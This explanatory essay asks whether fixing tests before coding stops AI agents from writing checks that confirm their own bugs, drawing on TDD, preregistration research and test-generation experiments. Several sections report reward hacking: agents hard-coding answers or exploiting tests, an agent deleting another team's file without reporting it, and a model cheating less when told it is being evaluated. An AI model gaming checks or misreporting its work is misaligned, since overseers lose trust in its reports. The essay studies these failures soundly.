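# Fixing the Checks Before the Solution: Does It Stop AI Agents From Verifying Their Own Mistakes?

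## What a self-confirming check is, and what it means to fix the check first

When asked for a program, an AI coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) usually writes tests as well, runs them and reports that they pass. The same thing happens outside programming when one system produces both an answer and the standard by which others will accept it. Here, a *check* is anything that people or programs use to decide whether work is acceptable, such as a test, a rubric, a formal property or a stated success criterion. A check is *self-confirming* when the same author writes both the check and the work, so that the check can pass because the author shaped it to the work or made the same mistake in both.

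One old remedy is to decide on the check before starting the work. Programmers do this in test-driven development, and scientists do it when they preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. How much this helps with AI agents depends on details that the phrase "checks first" can obscure, and a very small program is enough to show them.

### One discount, two tests

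Suppose a shop has this written requirement: *a 10% discount applies to orders of 100 euros or more*. An agent writes the following Python function.

```
def total(amount):
    if amount > 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

The comparison should be "greater than or equal to" (`>=`). With `>`, the price is wrong only for an order of exactly 100 euros, where the customer pays 100 euros instead of 90.

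Now the agent writes its tests. It has the function in front of it, so for the boundary case it runs `total(100)`, gets 100 back, and writes:

```
assert total(100) == 100
```

An assertion like this does nothing if the two sides are equal and stops with an error if they differ. Here they are equal, so the test passes, but the agent has only repeated the bug in the test. The agent may also add assertions that `total(50)` is 50 and `total(150)` is 135, which are correct and pass but don't test for the bug.

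A tester who works from the requirement reads "from 100 euros inclusive", takes 10% off 100 and writes:

```
assert total(100) == 90
```

This test fails on the agent's function. Changing `>` to `>=` makes it pass but makes the agent's own boundary test fail. The two tests cannot both be right, and running the code cannot show which one is.

The *specification* settles it. This is the statement of what the work should do, from which people derive checks, and here it is the shop's one-line requirement. A *test oracle* is whatever supplies the expected answer that a tester compares with a program's output. The oracle for the assertion with 90 is the requirement plus a little arithmetic, but the oracle for the assertion with 100 is the function under test, so that assertion compares the function with itself.

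Both boundary tests use the same input, and only the oracle differs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research records, logs the source of a test and the origin of its expected output in separate fields because a model may choose the inputs while another program supplies the answers. Taking expected answers from running code can also be legitimate. For example, someone translating an old program into a new language can use the old program as the oracle if the aim is to reproduce its behavior.

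### Honest error and optimisation for a pass

The agent in the discount example need not have acted in bad faith. It may have copied the function's output out of convenience. Or it may have missed the word "inclusive" when it first read the requirement, which would lead it to write `>` in the function and 100 in the test without copying either from the other.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, puts this shared blindness into a formula. Let *b* be the probability that the builder makes a certain kind of fault on a given task, and *t* the probability that the tester misses that fault when it is there. Both vary from task to task. If the two go wrong independently once the task is given, the average rate at which faults escape the pair is

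P(escape) = E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over tasks and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the tasks that trip the builder tend also to be the ones that trip the tester. To put invented numbers on it: suppose the builder gets a boundary wrong on 10% of tasks, and the tester misses 20% of boundary faults that somebody else has planted. Multiplying the two gives an escape rate of 2%. But if the tester misses 80% of the builder's own boundary faults, the rate is 8%, four times what independence would predict. Ghanem calls that multiple the coincident-failure ratio. It belongs to a pair, so the same tester may be independent of one builder and nearly worthless against another.

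An agent that tests its own work is presumably close to the worst pairing of builder and tester. The argument for this is stronger than the direct evidence. Ghanem cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem also cites some recent measurements on AI models that point the same way, but calls the wider claim, that models fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, a hypothesis. The formula also understates the problem for an agent that copies its expected answers from the code, because it assumes independence within a single task, whereas the builder's fault then directly causes the tester's miss.

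The other way a check can become self-confirming requires an incentive. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what people meant it to stand for. If success means passing a set of tests, and the agent writes the tests, the easiest way to succeed is to assert whatever the function already returns. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes current agents as often cheating, either by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work or by exploiting the tests themselves.

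Training can reward a model for passing a wrong check. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a reward score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader can be a set of tests. Because training adjusts the model based only on the score, passing a wrong test reinforces the behaviour that led to the pass as much as passing a correct test does.

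A pass looks the same whether it came from an honest error or from optimisation. The test tool compares 100 with 100 and reports a pass, whatever led the agent to put that number there. The agent's written reasoning helps only partly. MIRI cite Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, which suggests to Thaman that models often frame an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Deciding how far to trust a pass therefore requires asking how the check came about.

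Rates of reward hacking in general vary widely between current models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, gave agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as of December 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the tracker, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

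These scenarios cover all kinds of reward hacking, not just cases where agents write their own checks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report. This scenario involves no self-written test. The count also excludes honest errors, so the 0.8% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra produces a self-confirming check.

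The figures also vary a good deal with the choice of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% as Fable 5.2 on Gray Swan's measure, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing. In one trap environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to wonder whether a low score on a public test carries over to ordinary use.

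### The test-driven cycle

Programmers had a version of "checks first" long before they had AI agents. Extreme Programming, a software development method, introduced "test first programming" in the late 1990s, and Kent Beck's book *Test Driven Development by Example* followed in 2002. Beck later found that people disagreed about what "test-driven development" meant, so he restated the practice in five steps in a December 2023 article, *Canon TDD*. The programmer lists the scenarios to cover, turns exactly one into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, optionally tidies the design, and repeats until the list is empty.

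The loop is usually called red, green, refactor. Red is a failing test, green is a passing one, and refactoring means improving the code's structure without changing its behaviour. In the stricter version on the Clean Code Blog (2014), programmers write no production code until they have a failing test. They write only enough of the test to make it fail, and only enough code to make it pass.

Seeing the test fail first, and then pass, shows the programmer that it responds to the behaviour in question. In the shop example, before anyone has written the discount, `total` returns the amount unchanged. The assertion that `total(100)` is 90 fails, because the function returns 100. When the programmer adds the discount, the assertion passes. Shore (2005) describes the whole cycle as a series of small predictions about whether the test bar will turn red or green. The programmer checks each prediction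 immediately, and so discovers a wrong belief within a few lines of code.

When the self-confirming test goes through the same procedure, its assertion that `total(100)` is 100 passes immediately against the bare function. A test that passes before the discount exists cannot be checking the discount, and a programmer who expected it to fail has a reason to look again.

This protection fails when a programmer sincerely believes that no discount applies at 100, because they will predict green, see green and carry on. A red result can also mislead. The Clean Code Blog's rules count a test that does not compile as a failing test. Liang and colleagues distinguish between an uncompilable test, a broken environment and a failure that exposes the defect, and they accept only a failure that concerns the missing behaviour as a proper red step. They add that writing the test first does not by itself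 show that anyone observed such a failure.

### Four properties of a check

"Checks first" combines four properties: the check is written before the solution, its writer has not seen the solution, the solver may not edit the check, and the expected answer comes from the specification or some other authority outside the solution. Test-driven development as Beck describes it guarantees only the first property, and only for one test at a time. By the second test on the list, the programmer has already seen the code for the first. Under the Clean Code Blog's rules, the programmer even switches between a single test and its code a dozen or so times, adding a little to each. The same person writes both, may change either, and may take the expected answer from any source.

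The discount test shows how each property can hold without the other three.

An agent can save a test before the solution and still base the test on that solution. It can settle on `amount > 100` in its notes, work out that `total(100)` will be 100, save a test that expects 100, and only then save the function. The file dates show that the test came first, but the agent took the expected answer from a solution it had already worked out, and it can still edit the test.

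A tester can also be blind to the solution without having written the tests first. Suppose a second agent writes tests for an existing function without ever opening it. Its only instruction is that there is a discount around 100 euros, so it has to guess the boundary, and it guesses that exactly 100 euros gets no discount. Its tests then repeat the function's bug, even though the agent never saw it. Liang and colleagues give a similar warning that agents with separate role names may still share a model, a context or an incorrect specification.

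Locking the test and doing nothing else makes things worse. Suppose the first agent reads its own function and asserts that `total(100)` is 100, and someone then makes the test file read-only. Whoever later corrects `>` to `>=` will get a failing test that they are not allowed to change. But if the file stays editable, an agent that meets the correct test can tamper with it by changing 90 to 100 to get a pass. The same edit would be a correction if the shop had changed its policy that morning. Liang and colleagues point out that a pass after an edit to the test can reflect an improved specification or a weakened obligation, and that telling them apart takes a record of what changed and why, as well as independent evidence about the original requirement.

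Finally, the agent can write its test last, when it can see the function and edit both, and still take the expected answer from the requirement. It then writes 90 as the expected answer, and the test exposes the fault.

In this example, whether the check is self-confirming depends entirely on where the expected answer comes from. The other three properties matter because they can affect that answer. Writing the test before the code helps mainly because nobody can copy an output from a function that does not exist yet. Seeing the code may pull the expected answer towards whatever the code does, and experiments can measure this effect. Control over edits determines whether a correct answer stays in the test.

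Even a good source for a check, such as a written specification, can be wrong. Ghanem distinguishes three things a check may rest on: the model's own expectation, a written specification, and the requirement the system exists to meet. If the shop's owner meant "above 100 euros" but typed "from 100 euros inclusive", a test with all four properties will pass a program that wrongly takes ten euros off every order of exactly 100 euros.

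## Why a check fixed in advance is stronger evidence, and what preregistration shows

Even if the specification is right and every expected answer comes from it, a pass can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how the tester chose the inputs.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a share *e* of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester who has not seen the program draws *n* of those inputs at random and works out the right answers from the specification. Each draw misses the faulty inputs with probability 1 − *e*, so the program passes every check with probability

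P(pass) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the program is wrong on 5% of inputs, a single check exposes it one time in twenty. Its chance of passing every check is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59. A tester who wants to keep the risk of accepting such a program below 5% therefore needs 59 checks.

This is the chance that a bad program passes. It is easily confused with the chance that a passing program is bad, which also depends on how often the agent submits bad programs. If half its programs are right and half are wrong on 5% of inputs, fewer than 5% of the programs that pass 59 checks are bad. If nine in ten are wrong on 5% of inputs and the rest are right, about 30% of the passing programs are bad.

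Random draws are also a poor way to find rare faults. The shop's discount function was wrong only for orders of exactly 100 euros. If one order in a thousand is for that sum, the function has a 94% chance of passing 59 random checks, and getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 checks. A tester who reads the requirement and tests the boundary can find the fault with one check. So it's fine to choose checks deliberately, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the program.

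Suppose instead that the tester runs the program first, keeps the inputs it gets right and drops the others. Any program that is right on some inputs will then pass every check with probability 1, whether it is wrong on 5% of inputs or 95%, so the number of passing tests gives no information about *e*. This selection can be unintentional. An agent that tests the cases it had in mind when it wrote the code will tend to pick cases that the code handles.

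The formula requires the program and the checks to be independent, but it doesn't depend on when the checks were chosen. A tester could draw the inputs a week after the agent finished the program, and the calculation would still hold, because the program had no influence on the draw. But if the tester draws first and the agent then reads the tests, the agent can fit the program to them and the calculation fails. Fixing the checks in advance stops the program from influencing them, but the agent can still fit the program to the checks, and each attempt gives it more opportunity to do so.

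### Repeated attempts and feedback

Suppose an agent writes 100 candidate programs before anyone draws the checks, and hands over whichever one passes. If all 100 are wrong on 5% of inputs, then on average nearly five of them will pass 59 checks. The union bound, a standard rule of probability, limits the damage: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here that gives

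P(some bad candidate passes) ≤ 100 × (1 − *e*)ⁿ

and it takes 149 checks to push the right-hand side below 5%. The price rises slowly after that. A million candidates need 328 checks.

Agents usually write each candidate after learning what happened to the previous one, so the number of checks needed depends on how much they learn. An agent that learns only that each failed attempt was rejected, and stops at the first acceptance, has no new information for choosing its next program. It could therefore have written its whole list of 100 attempts before the checks were drawn, and 149 checks are still enough.

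If an agent is instead told which individual tests failed, the report on its first attempt can take 2ⁿ forms, where *n* is the number of tests. The agent may respond to each with a different second program, so a guarantee about the second program has to cover all of these possible programs.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general rule for this. They write about analysts who go back to the same dataset again and again, but a set of randomly drawn tests is a dataset too. If everything that the analyst has learned from the data so far fits into *k* bits, or *k* yes-or-no answers, then at most 2ᵏ different analyses can come next. If one analysis fixed in advance would mislead with probability β, the analysis that the analyst actually runs satisfies

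P(misleading result) ≤ 2ᵏ × β

When β is (1 − *e*)ⁿ and *e* is 5%, offsetting each bit of feedback takes about 13.5 extra checks. A full report on every test reveals one bit per check. More checks cannot restore the guarantee, because each one reveals far more feedback than it offsets.

A program can still be good after the guarantee is lost. An agent that learns that `total(100)` failed might reread the requirement and correct the comparison, which is how a programmer would want it to use the feedback. Another agent could respond to the same report by adding a special case for each failing input. Its program would also pass every check, but it would still be wrong on other inputs.

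Machine learning researchers have the same difficulty with the *holdout set*, the data they set aside to measure how well a trained model does on new cases. Dwork and colleagues note that researchers rarely use it only once. They use it to tune settings, or repeatedly submit entries to a competition that scores everyone on the same holdout. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simulation by Freedman, in which an analyst picks the variables that look related to an outcome and then runs a regression on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when there are none.

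They propose limiting the feedback. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are far apart, the analyst gets a figure with random noise added. The analyst can then use a holdout of *n* cases to answer a number of questions exponential in *n*, provided that they overfit (fit quirks of the sample that don't hold elsewhere) at most about *n*² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a mechanism that returns only yes or no. A scientist would explore one part of the data freely and use the mechanism to confirm hypotheses on the rest before publishing.

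The equivalent for programming would be a hidden set of tests that returns only "accepted" or "rejected". A bare rejection, however, is not much help in finding a bug. The worked numbers above also assume random, independent draws, and hand-written tests are neither, so I would not use the numbers to certify a real suite. They do show how quickly detailed feedback uses up the assurance the checks gave at the start.

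### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since the nineteenth century, but with theories and observations instead of programs and tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the dispute. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason adds the support, so a lucky guess gains no support from being made first.

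Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two now assert the same sequence on the same evidence, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher explains that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Someone guessing would get them all right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, which is the earlier formula for the faulty program with *e* = 1/2. The first person had already seen the 99 tosses, so they would have matched them with or without a reliable method.

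Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. It then makes little difference who predicted the tosses and who recited them, since anyone can see the pattern and expect it to continue. On Lange's account, the advantage in Maher's version comes from what the successful predictions reveal, that something ties an apparently random sequence together, rather than from prediction as such.

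Some philosophers after Karl Popper asked whether a theorist had used a fact to build a theory, rather than when the fact became known. Popper had counted a prediction as novel if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory, which makes the strength of the evidence depend on when people happened to learn a fact. On the later view, evidence is "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, however old the evidence is. Elie Zahar's example was the known behaviour of Mercury's orbit, which he says Einstein did not use to construct the theory of relativity. John Worrall, who helped develop this view, rejects any role for timing as such.

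Using data to build a theory may itself matter only as a sign of some other problem. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how well the evidence supports the theory. Many defenders of prediction largely agree, and hold the weaker view that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of some other merit. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober propose that this merit is the absence of overfitting. Real data contain errors, and a theorist who works to match them too closely will build those errors into the theory, which cannot happen with data the theorist never had.

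Fitting known data can also give a hypothesis excellent support. Colin Howson imagines drawing a large number of tickets from an urn and then proposing that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in the sample. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was taken straight from them.

Deborah Mayo's account explains both kinds of case and is the easiest to apply to software. For Mayo, a hypothesis has passed a *severe* test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the full list of scores. The result is bound to fit the list, but the test is still as severe as a test can be, because a false average would not fit. The formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ measures severity in this sense, since it gives the probability that a wrong program passes. By the same standard, copying 100 from the discount function's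 own output is not a test, while working out 90 from the requirement is, regardless of when the check was written.

As far as I can tell, this means timing has no force of its own, but it is still useful because an outsider can verify the date on a file and usually can't verify what its author had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that theorists may tailor a theory to a known fact without being aware of it, and an agent's account of its own reasoning is no more reliable. If the author could not have known the result, nobody has to ask whether the theory was tailored to it. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes a scientist who passes off data already in hand as a prediction, and quotes a remark by Gardner that this would be as dishonest as fabricating results. Preregistration makes that lie harder to tell, since anyone can look up the dated record.

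### Declaring the outcome before the trial

A medical researcher who measures twenty outcomes and reports the one that improved has chosen the check after seeing the result. If the treatment does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Declaring a primary outcome in advance prevents the researcher from choosing one after seeing the results, if the researcher sticks to it.

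Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

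Registration and date coincide exactly in these data, so we cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some rival explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, because about the same share of trials compared treatments with a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary cardiac care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link causal.

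I find the later group's results on other outcomes more persuasive than the headline comparison. Twelve of the 25 registered trials (48%) found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the declared one, not far below the earlier 57%. If those researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome afterwards, they might have reported about as many successes as their predecessors.

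*Registered reports* bind researchers more tightly. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide for neuropsychologists, explains that the journal sends the study plan to reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes with the editor's approval, though they may add unplanned analyses at the end.

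In a 2019 conference talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel compared 68 registered reports in psychology with 142 ordinary papers from the same years. In 43% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, the results at least partly supported the first hypothesis that the paper mentioned. In their 2021 article, Scheel and colleagues reported nearly the same figures, 44% and 96%.

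The fixed plan can't be credited with this whole difference. The promise of publication also brings into print null results that might otherwise have gone unpublished, and that alone would lower the share of positive results. The kinds of study also differed. In the 2019 sample, 42 of the 68 registered reports were replications of earlier work, and none of the ordinary papers were. Of the 26 registered reports that were not replications, 54% had positive results, still far below the 96% for ordinary papers, though the sample is small.

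Where researchers register a plan but have no promise of publication, the differences are smaller and less consistent. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, summarise a psychology comparison that excluded registered reports and paired each registered study with a related unregistered one. Both groups had about 68% positive findings. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Among articles that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 61 of 134 preregistered studies (45.5%) and 608 of 1,072 others (56.7%), a gap they consider too small to matter in practice. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a 2026 review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, found at least one significant effect in 21 of 26 preregistered studies (80.8%) and 475 of 489 others (97.1%). Sample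 sizes were similar in the two groups, but 26 studies is a small number for this comparison.

All of these comparisons are observational, and researchers who choose to register their studies may be more careful in other ways, or may work on questions where a null result is more likely. The share of positive results is also an indirect measure of honesty. It would fall if researchers stopped choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, but also if they began testing bolder hypotheses.

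### Detail and enforcement

Registering an outcome constrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, taking the outcomes from the protocol or registry entry that predated each trial. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change.

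In 58 of the 67 trials, the team found discrepancies that broke the guideline. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

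COMPare has no comparison group of unregistered trials, so these trials might have been even worse without registration. The team also did not judge whether each switch made the treatment look better, so its figures measure compliance rather than bias. Compliance still matters, because a check fixed in advance is of little use if researchers don't follow it.

Bennett and colleagues found something similar in sports science. Of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. Most of the "preregistered" hypotheses in their comparison were therefore not fixed in advance in any useful sense, which may partly explain why the gap was so small.

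In economics, researchers can study the effect of a detailed plan separately from the effect of registration, because the field's main registry for randomised trials doesn't require an analysis plan. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of the 83 had a plan stating which hypotheses the researchers would test and how. *P-hacking*, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant, leaves a surplus of results just above the significance threshold. To look for it, Brodeur and colleagues compared how many of the 15,992 test results fell just above the threshold and how many fell just below.

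Registration alone made no detectable difference, with results in registered trials only about 2 percentage points less likely to fall on the significant side of the threshold. Among registered trials, though, results from those with a plan were about 10 percentage points less likely to do so than results from those without. Estimated publication bias was also smaller with a plan. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it was registered without one.

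The unregistered trials weaken the case that the plan itself made the difference. Their figure for publication bias was 1.67, between the other two, and trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer just-significant results than they did. Part of the contrast therefore comes from how badly registered trials without a plan performed. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that differences in who chooses to register could be responsible. They also call this part of their work exploratory because they had not preregistered it. And they counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, so some researchers may have registered when data were already coming in.

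How much a registration constrains a researcher also depends on its wording. About a third of the estimates in the registered economics articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations were so broad that they ruled out almost nothing. For example, a researcher who registers "health outcomes" rather than "incidence of cardiac arrest" can later report almost any medical measure. Still, Brodeur and colleagues found no clear evidence that specific registrations went with less p-hacking.

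Wiseman and Watt's own 2026 data come from parapsychology, whose registry at the University of Edinburgh is unusually strict. Administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. The accepted plan goes on a public website, and researchers can't change or withdraw it once testing has begun. Results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals and years. Of the registered experiments, 33% had at least one supported hypothesis, compared with 63% of the unregistered ones.

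If psychic abilities don't exist, nearly every supported hypothesis in parapsychology is a mistake, so a fall from 47% to 16% is a fall in errors and not a loss of real discoveries. The other comparisons don't support that inference as directly. The weaknesses are that Watt helped found the registry, that the two authors coded the studies themselves, and that of the 53 confirmatory studies, 8 had yet to report results and another 5 had stopped early.

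Wiseman and Watt argue that registries reduce questionable practices only when they come with substantial scrutiny and transparency. The evidence doesn't fully support "only", because nobody has compared a strict and a lax registry within one field. But the largest gaps outside medicine come from registered reports and the Edinburgh registry, where someone other than the researcher reviews the plan and controls changes to it. There is much less evidence that simply filing an entry helps. For checks on an agent's work, I take this as a reason to care less about the timestamp on a test file than about how specific the tests are and who can alter them.

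Even under the strict Edinburgh rules, the 16% is about three times what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Wiseman and Watt point out that registered experiments can still suffer from poor randomisation, or from participants picking up ordinary sensory cues. A researcher can follow a reviewed, unalterable plan exactly and still get a false positive because the experiment was flawed.

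## Tests written with and without sight of the code

Nobody can check what a human author had in mind when writing a test, but an experimenter can come close with a language model. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its *context*, which is the text it receives before it starts plus whatever it has written since. An experimenter can include a program in the context in one run, leave it out in another, and keep the rest the same. Any consistent difference between the two sets of tests then comes from seeing the program.

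### How code in the context changes a test

A model writes a test one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything in its context to compute a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it is testing the shop's discount function and has written `assert total(100) ==`. If the context holds only the requirement, a 10% discount on orders of 100 euros or more, the likely continuation is 90. If the context also holds the faulty function, 100 becomes more likely, because the function checks `amount > 100`, gets false, and returns the amount unchanged. Nothing in the context indicates that the requirement outranks the function unless the prompt adds it. And in the code that models learn from, tests presumably tend to sit next to programs that pass them, so predicting the value the program returns is usually correct.

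Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this shift directly using Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes both the buggy code and the developers' fixes. One of the buggy functions should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if they are stored as different types of object. The buggy version returns false whenever the types differ. A model that had this version in its context wrote a test that expected false for matching text of different types.

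They call a test *misguided* if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code, and *effective* if it does the reverse. For a test T made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and code C in the context, they computed the score

S(T, C) = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

which is the average log probability per token. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable test. When DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring, misguided tests averaged −1.21 with the buggy code in the context and −1.31 with the fixed code. Effective tests moved the other way, from −1.30 to −1.23. These differences look small, but they accumulate over a whole test. At 0.10 per token, a test of 50 tokens becomes about 150 times as probable.

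Two other models, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern. Each model scored only tests written by models from other developers, so a preference for its own style can't explain the result. The tests were the same in both conditions, and only the code presented with them changed.

### Five models and their own faulty programs

A shift in probabilities matters only if it changes how many bugs the tests catch. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) counted the bugs caught in an experiment reported in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used programming tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which supply a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests for each task. Five models wrote ten programs for each task. From the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers discarded any that failed more than half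 of the benchmark's tests, then kept the one for each task that failed the fewest. Every program in the experiment therefore has an error that is fairly hard to notice.

The same model then wrote tests for its program. In what the researchers call the agentic workflow, it wrote them in the same conversation as the program. The researchers inserted the saved program as the model's own reply, so that all the methods faced identical faults. In their test-driven workflow, the model started a new conversation that contained only the task description. The researchers measured the *fault detection rate*, the share of faulty programs for which at least one test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one.

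Tests written from the description caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. The gap appeared in all five models and under every prompting method tested. The table shows the lead of tests written from the description alone over each alternative, in percentage points.

| Model | Description plus code | Same conversation as the code | Summary of the code first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification |
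|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. (The same-conversation column averages 12.7 points and the chain-of-thought column 14.4. Konstantinou and colleagues state 11.7 and 13.4, which look like slips and don't affect the argument.)

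In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes any tests. In chain-of-verification, it drafts the tests, answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and then revises them. Neither method closed the gap, probably because the model still had the faulty program in its context during the extra reasoning.

When a model had the code, adding the task description improved fault detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the improvement was not significant for any of the five models. They made little use of the correct requirement even though it was in the context.

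Tests written from the descriptions caught more faults even though there were fewer of them. GPT-5 mini wrote 1,521 tests from the descriptions and 2,086 in the same conversation as the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 from the descriptions and 7,789 under chain-of-verification. Coverage doesn't explain the difference either, since the tests in both workflows ran between 95% and 99% of the lines in the programs.

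Konstantinou and colleagues also measured how many faults the tests *triggered*. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the correct one behave differently, whatever the test asserts about the result. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Konstantinou and colleagues think the likely explanation is that tests written with the code in view quite often paired an input that triggered the fault with the wrong expected answer, as `total(100) == 100` does. They didn't check the expected answers directly.

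The name "test-driven workflow" is misleading. In both workflows, the faulty program already existed when the model wrote its tests, and nobody then wrote a program against those tests. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing the code and doesn't test whether writing tests first helps. An agent that finishes its program and then writes tests from the requirement in a fresh session should get the same benefit. A conversation that contains the code also differs from a fresh one in other ways, such as length. But the code itself is probably the cause, because the "description plus code" comparison used fresh sessions throughout and its gaps are about as large.

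Even the better tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had deliberately kept the least obvious fault for each task. The 25% detection rate is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary bugs such tests would catch. The study also used small or inexpensive models, not the strongest of 2026. Because every program in the study was faulty, the detection rate can't show how often the same tests would have rejected a correct program.

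The researchers repeated the experiment on MBPP with three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Tests written from these alone still beat tests written from the full description plus the code, by 10.6 to 14.0 points. But MBPP consists of introductory exercises, where a model can often guess the task. A vague description of a company's pricing rules would leave far more room for error.

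### Bugs from real projects

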